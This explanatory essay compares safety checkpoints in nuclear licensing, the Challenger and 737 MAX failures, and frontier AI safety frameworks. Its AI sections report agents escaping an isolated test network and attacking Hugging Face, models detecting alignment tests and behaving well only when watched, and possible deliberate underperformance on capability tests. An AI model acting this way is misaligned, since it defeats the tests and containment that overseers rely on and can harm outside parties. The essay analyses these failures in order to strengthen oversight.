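- **Suppliers.** Under an optional new quality standard, the NRC could stop overseeing some of the companies that make reactor parts.
- **Longer approvals.** Site permits would no longer expire, though their time-sensitive data would need updating after 20 years. License renewals could last 40 years instead of 20.

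Building a turbine hall early doesn't affect the reactor's safety and could save a year. But the company will have spent more by the time the NRC decides, which brings back part of the problem that the combined license solved. The NRC could reduce this problem by stating in advance that it will ignore the spending.

There is a good case for letting operators make more changes without approval. Vogtle's builders had to ask for approval of changes that the NRC now thinks may not have mattered to safety. But small increases in risk accumulate. Thirty changes that each raised the frequency of core damage by 2 percent would together raise it by 81 percent. Operators could guard against this by comparing the plant's risk after each change with its risk when first licensed, instead of with its risk just before the change.

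Defining credible events is the riskiest of the five, because engineers don't design a plant's main safety systems for events they have ruled out. Before Fukushima, Japanese safety officials told operators that they didn't need to plan for a prolonged loss of all power. Data-backed thresholds would still help with hazards that have long records, such as ordinary equipment failures, but much less with tsunamis.

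In September the NRC proposed a second package of rule changes that would relax some earthquake design requirements and change how it imposes new rules on existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Some advocates of faster licensing would have preferred smaller changes. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), for example, wants lower fees and an end to mandatory hearings, but recommends "narrowly targeted adjustments rather than sweeping change".

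### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition the joints opened slightly, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas from escaping, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

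On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected the rings to be at about 29°F at liftoff. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and that flight had leaked more soot past its rings than any other. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He had a point, because NASA had set a minimum air temperature of 31°F for the shuttle as a whole but no limit for the joints. He also noted that gas had leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers withdrew the recommendation against launching.

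Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that NASA had wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, whereas a normal review requires proof that it is safe. This reversal decided the outcome because whichever side had to prove its case would lose. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the flight record could not prove that 29°F was either safe or dangerous.

The record did contain a warning that the engineers had not set out clearly. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights and found damaged rings in the joints on seven of them. All four launches below 65°F were among the seven, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all have damage is about 1 in 250. The engineers' charts left out the undamaged flights, nearly all of them warm, so the pattern was hard to see. (Choosing 65°F after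 looking at the data makes it seem somewhat stronger than it is.)

### How a defect comes to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for years and described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that most of the managers had followed NASA's rules. Her explanation was the "normalization of deviance", in which an organization gradually accepts something that its own design did not allow for:

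1. Engineers find an unexpected defect. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring, which was not supposed to happen at all.
2. They analyze it and find a reason to think it is tolerable. Tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal.
3. The next flights return safely, and the damage stays within the new limit.
4. Worse damage appears, and the engineers start again from what they now consider normal.

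NASA claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded the O-rings only a third of the way to failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, answered that the rings weren't designed to erode, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

Small samples make the third step more persuasive than it should be. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12 percent per flight. Even if each of the seven flights with damaged rings had a 1-in-20 chance of disaster, the chance that all seven would return safely was 70 percent. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 safe flights to demonstrate.

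The presidential commission put more blame on individuals than Vaughan did, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Both accounts can be right, because managers give in to a customer's pressure more easily when the defect has done no harm for several years.

### Fifteen crashes on paper

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Its new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upward. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and the one in use on this flight was faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the failure to deal with a single bad sensor an egregious example of a common type of mistake.

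Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover, mainly by switching off the motor that MCAS used. On 3 December its analysts estimated that if nobody fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal accidents and 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. Under the usual standard, Bloomfield and Rushby write, engineers should not expect even one failure of the worst kind in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

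The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the warning to protect passengers until Boeing had a fix. The analysts assumed the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft. If each flies for 30 years, 15.4 accidents come to one per 9,400 aircraft-years. If a fix takes ten months and an average of 400 aircraft are flying, the chance of another crash in that time is about 3.5 percent, and the expected number of deaths is about seven. American transport officials valued a life at roughly $10 million, so the expected loss of life comes to $70 million, while grounding the fleet would cost billions.

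The calculation depends almost entirely on the analysts' assumption that 99 crews in 100 would recover when MCAS misfired. If only half recovered, there would be nearly two crashes and about 340 deaths over the same ten months, and the case for grounding would be very strong.

There were already reasons to doubt the 99 percent figure. Two crews had faced the fault on the Lion Air aircraft. The first recovered, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed the next day. If 99 percent of crews could cope, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would have been only about 2 percent. Neither crew had received the FAA's warning, so later crews were likely to do somewhat better. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

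The first crash had also come early, when the whole fleet had flown for only about 150 aircraft-years. At the analysts' rate, the chance of a crash by then was less than 2 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the FAA would not have done the analysis without a crash. Still, the FAA could have tested the assumption cheaply by putting 30 ordinary airline crews in a simulator without telling them what to expect.

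The FAA's head of aviation safety later told congressional investigators that he had not known about the analysis. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor as instructed, but they could not move the tail surface by hand at that speed and turned the motor back on. China grounded the aircraft within a day and European regulators followed. On 12 March the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so a day later, when satellite data linked the two crashes. Like NASA, the FAA had expected the people who wanted to stop to prove that continuing was unsafe.

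### How Boeing came to approve its own work

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long authorized some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these people itself. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selects and manages them, and the FAA oversees the company. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

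By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Earlier that year Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the Boeing designated employees who answered reported undue pressure. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS looking minor, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

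An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was effective, and flying became far safer during the decades in which the FAA used it. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident that happened because engineers failed to build a system to its specification. They attribute the accidents to specifications that overlooked a hazard. This distinction may explain both the good safety record and the MAX crashes.

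Regulators can therefore probably trust manufacturers to check that software meets its specification, but they should keep control of the assumptions behind that specification, such as how fast a startled pilot reacts. Congress moved in this direction in December 2020, when it limited the FAA's ability to delegate certification of critical design features before reviewing the assumptions about pilots.

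### Deadlines, doubts and waivers

Schedule pressure works because everyone can see the disadvantages of waiting. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to fly 24 a year by 1990. A regulator can safely work to a deadline if it refuses any application it hasn't finished reviewing by then, which gives the applicant a reason to send complete documents and answer questions quickly. Approving applications by default when time runs out shifts the burden of proof from the applicant to the regulator.

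How the NRC handles its own deadlines, which now include a maximum of 18 months for a new reactor, will matter. Michele Sampson, an NRC manager, told a public meeting in August that meeting the one-year target for license renewals depends on a good application, and that complications can slow a review, Nuclear News reported. Contested hearings will also start before the staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America. That saves months, but people challenging a license may have to argue before they have seen the staff's conclusions.

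In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights. Engineers asked for satellite images of the wing, but managers turned them down because nobody could show that the damage was dangerous. Columbia broke up on its return, killing seven more astronauts. The investigation board, which Vaughan assisted, found that NASA had again reversed the burden of proof by leaving engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

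Waivers are sometimes necessary, since no rulebook fits every case, but they are easy to repeat. In July 1985, after gas had burned through an O-ring, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on further launches. He then waived it for every flight, including Challenger's last. By 2003 the shuttle program had more than 3,000 waivers for its most critical parts, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years.

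An expiry date alone would not have helped in 1985, because Mulloy already had to decide again before each launch and made the same decision every time. The Columbia board recommended taking such decisions away from managers who also had a schedule to meet and letting only an independent engineering authority waive technical requirements.

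## Checkpoints in frontier AI development

At frontier AI developers, the people who decide whether a model may pass a safety checkpoint are mostly executives who also have a schedule to meet. No agency licenses the models, so the companies write their own rules and publish them in documents usually called safety frameworks.

### From a test to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

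1. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance as the threshold.
2. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, test how close a new model comes to it.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or nobody can rule that out, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection for the weights.
4. Someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough.
5. The company publishes a summary of the tests and its reasoning.

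The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
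| What follows | Planned safeguards and a written assessment of the remaining risk | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | A safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use for some risks |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | An internal governance body |

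Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

A reactor's leak test has a fixed limit, but the capability thresholds for frontier AI describe abilities in words. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It now argues from whatever evidence seems best at the time. This approach is reasonable when tests go out of date within months, but it leaves the company more room to interpret a worrying result.

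### Anthropic's promise to pause

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company deploy or store a model only if it was well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If neither condition was met, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the safeguards were in place. The policy's change log describes this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

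In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that the danger depends on every developer, and that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

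In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, but it does not fully explain the change. According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), Anthropic's policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without such safeguards. The company could have kept the pause as its default and used that exception when needed.

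Anthropic gave up the commitment just as keeping it was becoming more likely to require a sacrifice. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers a close race against a company whose precautions are doubtful, which is when a promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

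OpenAI has loosened its rules as well. It had previously said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Its 2025 framework allows the release of more dangerous models with safeguards, and the company may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed the attention to internal use but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

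### When Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress is observed or expected to double, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A single year would therefore have to bring the 81-fold gain (9 × 9) that normally takes two.

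Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". Clarifying a vague rule is better than leaving it vague, but Anthropic has to pass this checkpoint itself and was rewriting it as it approached.

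On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a model and the second is about where the company's research is going. He also defends relying on forecasts, because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders cannot see the forecasts, and Anthropic did not state in the filing how much acceleration it expects or when.

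Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. The policy calls for Anthropic to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to examine its models more systematically for bad aims. It also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. Because Anthropic based its decision on future models, it could argue that this review is not yet required. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

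Three weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two further precautions, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The company was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment (how well its aims match what people intend). It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The policy specifies neither precaution, so the company can presumably shorten or drop them without breaking it.

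These checkpoints influence what companies do. They force staff to look for particular dangers and give outsiders a written standard to quote. But none of them can make a company stop when its leaders want to continue.

### What a safety case adds to a test

Google requires a safety case at some of its thresholds, and Anthropic recommends similar arguments for the whole industry. A safety case consists of a claim about what is safe, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

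Suppose a developer wants to test how well its agents can hack. In a trial run, agents attempt 1,000 easy tasks and never leave their isolated network. If the rule is that no agent may escape, they pass. A safety case would have to explain why none escaped:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents in this test cannot harm anyone outside the company |
| Argument | To do harm, an agent would have to reach the internet and then act before staff stopped it. The network prevents the first and monitoring prevents the second |
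| Evidence | Security specialists failed to break out, drills show how fast staff respond, and there have been no unexplained alarms |

Writing this down exposes a gap in the trial run. Agents that find every task easy have no reason to look for a way out, so the 1,000 clean runs are little evidence of what agents would do on harder tasks. It also makes clear that if one agent reaches the internet, the claim loses half its support, and the test should stop until somebody has repaired the argument. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

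British nuclear engineers have used formal safety cases since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term without much of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Under most proposals for AI, developers would start the safety case when the model is finished and use it only to judge whether the model is safe to deploy.

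An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument that it is safe. By contrast, a safety case written after an AI model is finished can often show little more than that the testers found nothing wrong.

Feakins and his co-authors also found a published example of a safety case that claims a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A reviewer can't tell what the evidence is supposed to prove. They warn that badly done safety cases become "paper safety", documents that approve a decision already made.

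AI developers cannot design a model part by part, as engineers design an engine, because its abilities emerge from training. This limits the comparison, but developers still make many choices that affect safety. For example, they can remove information about weapons from the training data or avoid designs that make a model's reasoning unreadable. A safety case could record these choices and the reasons for them before training begins.

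Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should itself require collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Either way, somebody other than the developer has to judge the result. Anthropic accepts this and says it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough.

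### Models that recognize tests

A safety case for an AI model usually relies on behavioral tests, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This can remove most of a test's value. Suppose that before testing there is a 10 percent chance that a model is untrustworthy, meaning that it misbehaves in half of the situations it thinks are real but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The model then behaves well in ten test scenarios.

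- If an untrustworthy model never suspected a test, it would have only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through all ten. The clean result cuts the chance that the model is untrustworthy from 10 percent to about 0.01 percent.
- If it suspected a test 96 percent of the time, it would misbehave in only 2 percent of scenarios and would have an 82 percent chance of getting through all ten. The clean result cuts the chance only to 8.3 percent.

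With a hundred scenarios, the chance would fall to about 1.5 percent, but only if the model's detection of each test were independent of the others. If all hundred shared a telltale feature, such as an obviously invented company name, the extra ninety would barely lower the chance.

The 96 percent figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model may also suspect a test during ordinary work, and if it cannot distinguish tests from real tasks, its good behavior in tests should carry over to real tasks. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test during real tasks. They can build scenarios from records of real work, or try to suppress the suspicion inside the model and see whether its behavior changes.

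A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of ability to stay below a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. In that case, safeguards that work even if the model is untrustworthy, such as a network it can't leave, deserve more weight than the model's good behavior.

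### Before training, internal use or release

Most public debate is about whether a model is safe to release. The model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check at that point would have missed it. A developer can also check before training or before internal use:

| Check before | What the developer knows | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
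|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Results from earlier models and forecasts of the new one | All harm from the new model, including theft of its weights | Abilities nobody predicted |
| Internal use | Test results from the model itself | Attacks by the company's own agents, and sabotage of later models | How millions of customers will use it |
| Release | Test results and experience inside the company | Misuse by customers, and irreversible publication of the weights | Everything that happened before release |

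The check before training has the weakest evidence, because developers can forecast roughly how strong a model will be but not every ability it will have. This check is most useful for questions that don't depend on the model's exact abilities, such as whether security is good enough to protect its weights. Amodei's six-week delay is partly of this kind.

For agents, the check before internal use matters most, because companies give new models real work soon after training them. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The analysis is useful to outsiders, but a 30-day deadline is slow as a safeguard. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within five days of getting back onto the internet on 8 July.

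The attack also happened during a test of the model's hacking ability, the kind of test meant to inform a checkpoint. Testing a capable enough agent is itself dangerous and needs its own check. Developers could start with easy tasks, few tools and no network access, and expand these only after each stage goes as predicted, much as operators raise a new reactor's power in stages.

### What the law requires

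California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. A developer that does not follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

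That gives the checkpoints some legal force, but the company still decides what they require. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework that satisfies the law may also be less demanding than the company's main policy, so breaking a promise in the main policy may not be illegal. OpenAI (2026) explained its compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice in a separate document in May, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents.

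The EU Code of Practice goes further by having the companies that sign it promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must send the AI Office a model report explaining that judgment by the time they put the model on the European market, although they can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if they send an interim report. The AI Office does not have to approve the report first, so people will usually have started using a model before the Office has it restricted or withdrawn.

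Congress is considering stronger powers for the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would move the burden of proof to the developer, as in reactor licensing. Both the MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give the government this power over individual models but would not set binding safety standards for all developers. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but none of the three bills is law.

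Approval before release would help most with misuse by customers and with models whose weights the developer plans to publish. To prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, a law would also have to cover testing and internal use, where requiring approval could slow everyday research. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving a company's general procedure for internal use and requiring separate permission only for unusually dangerous models or tests.

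### Why one company finds it hard to stop alone

Suppose three developers are each about to take a step that adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each could remove that risk by pausing to make its step safe, but the pause would cost it $2 billion in lost business. In a catastrophe, each of the three would lose its entire $100 billion.

If one company pauses alone, it removes 1 percentage point of risk, which is worth $1 billion to it. The pause costs it $2 billion, so it continues. If all three pause, each avoids 3 percentage points of risk, worth $3 billion, and comes out $1 billion ahead. All three would therefore sign an agreement to pause, but once the others have paused, each could gain $1 billion by breaking it.

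If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, even a single company's pause would be worth $10 billion to society. To justify not pausing alone, Anthropic's argument requires that less careful companies would take over the work and add back most of the risk, because the cost to Anthropic is not enough by itself. This is plausible for a long pause by a leading company, but much less so for a pause of a few weeks.

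Companies have made short pauses on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI halted training of an advanced model over security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). It later said that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, despite a real competitive disadvantage. These pauses are evidence that a company can stop despite competition, but OpenAI could end them whenever it chose. Committing in advance to pause for as long as the safeguards take is a much bigger sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only together with the rest of the industry, and that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't automate its research.

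### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers set limits together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), the essay also argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

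In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit can hold for a while even if it later rises. But the essay did not say who would enforce the limits.

Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity, a yardstick that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers train it further with rewards. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a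 Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

Perplexity has some advantages as a limit. It is a single number that developers can measure before a model starts work as an agent. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one such measure and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors.

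In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. Each company measures it on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.76 at Anthropic. Loss also leaves out everything a model learns in later training. GPT-4o and o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used. If developers capped only loss, they would probably put more effort into training with rewards, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

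Pachocki had acknowledged the first two problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much the second matters. Among models with published weights, performance at a fixed perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as that of the best models overall (range 35 to 75 percent). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most about halve the pace of progress. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, so the cap would only return it to its earlier speed. Developers might also get around the cap faster once they had a reason to.

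A better limit would probably combine loss with tests of the finished model, and outsiders would have to measure both. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies, while OpenAI's two essays do not mention outside checks. An outside body could keep a secret collection of text and score every company's models on it.

An agreed number could also make cooperation easier. Mengesha cites experiments in which people could avoid a shared disaster by contributing enough money to a common fund. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Nobody knows at what loss AI becomes dangerous, but companies can still agree on a limit if they can see whether the others are keeping to it.

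Developers would also need a reason to keep to the agreement themselves. Mengesha suggests that they file plans with a public authority, stating what they will do if certain events occur, and post bonds that they lose if they fail to act. In the example of the three developers, a bond of more than $1 billion would make breaking the agreement unprofitable. California's maximum fine for a developer that breaks its own framework is $1 million.

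## What these safeguards cost and how they can backfire

Any pause, audit or license that holds back a new model delays its benefits along with its dangers. If some of those benefits are lives saved, people can die because of the delay. The best evidence that caution can have this effect comes from the reactors that Japan and Germany switched off after the Fukushima accident.

### Deaths from switching off reactors

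Japan got about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, and by May 2012 every reactor was shut down. Power companies burned more imported fuel and raised their prices. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, because people used less heating in very cold weather. They cited an earlier projection of about 130 eventual deaths from radiation, roughly a tenth as many.

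*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) gives a much larger number, attributing nearly 7,710 early deaths a year to the government's campaigns to save electricity. The campaigns had asked households to set air conditioners to 28°C or use fans instead, and the danger was greatest on extremely hot days. Electricity-saving targets for the summer of 2011 ranged from zero in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, to 15 percent around Tokyo. The targets depended largely on how much each region had relied on reactors, so He and Tanaka could compare deaths at the same temperatures under different targets.

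The two studies disagree about summer, when Neidell's group found no effect. Tanaka and He suggest that this is because the earlier study looked only at prices, which explain just 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use. Appeals and social pressure probably accounted for most of the rest. Japan recorded fewer than 1,100 heatstroke deaths a year in 2011–2014, but this is compatible with Tanaka and He's higher estimate because death certificates miss many heat deaths, which doctors often attribute to heart disease. Their estimate may still be too high, because it assumes that nothing else made regions with high targets more vulnerable to heat in those years, and some of those regions were recovering from an earthquake.

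Many of these deaths also depended on how the government shared out the electricity shortage. Guojun He told Context that when drought cuts hydropower in China, officials restrict factories' electricity use and spare households.

Closing Germany's nuclear reactors increased air pollution. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine learning model on hourly power plant data to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and they estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated 1,100 deaths a year. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that the published results cover the years up to 2019 and account for the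 extra wind and solar power that Germany built because of the closures.

Germany built enough renewable power to replace the lost nuclear output, but the new wind and solar plants could have replaced coal instead. Grist reports that, by the researchers' estimate, Germany would have burned a third less coal for electricity if it had kept its reactors. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world needs in the long term. His criticism of the study's scope is fair, but it does not refute the estimate of deaths.

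Other estimates of the death toll vary widely. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, gives 19,200 deaths from the loss of 800 terawatt-hours of nuclear power, assuming coal replaced 98 percent of it. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025), which uses hourly generation data, gives 5,800. Over twelve years, these totals average roughly 500 to 1,600 deaths a year.

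Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. The Fukushima figures support them. That accident cost about €130 billion, and Germany had closed about ten reactors by 2019. To justify €3 billion to €8 billion a year, each of the ten would have needed a yearly chance of such an accident between 1 in 430 and 1 in 160. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000. Even if a German accident cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the reactors would have had to be more than twice as dangerous as the benchmark. (This leaves out the savings on nuclear waste, which are hard to estimate.)

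A shutdown is a different policy from oversight, reporting or checkpoints. People died because their country lost electricity it was already using, and inspecting a plant's logs takes no electricity away. The AI equivalent of a shutdown would be switching off models that hospitals already depend on. But a new checkpoint can have the same effect as a shutdown when regulators apply it to something already running. Japan made every existing reactor meet new standards before it could restart, and ten years after the accident only about ten had done so.

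### What regulation adds to the cost of a reactor

Safety rules can also cause deaths over time if they make reactors so expensive that power companies burn coal instead. American reactors did become expensive. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared construction costs in seven countries and found that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident ended up costing between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars. South Korea's costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008.

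South Korea had one main utility that repeatedly built similar reactors, so lighter regulation is only one possible explanation for its low costs. Jonathan Koomey and other critics objected that the comparison left out interest during construction and that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been independently audited. In 2012 Korean officials discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the low cost may have come from skipped checks.

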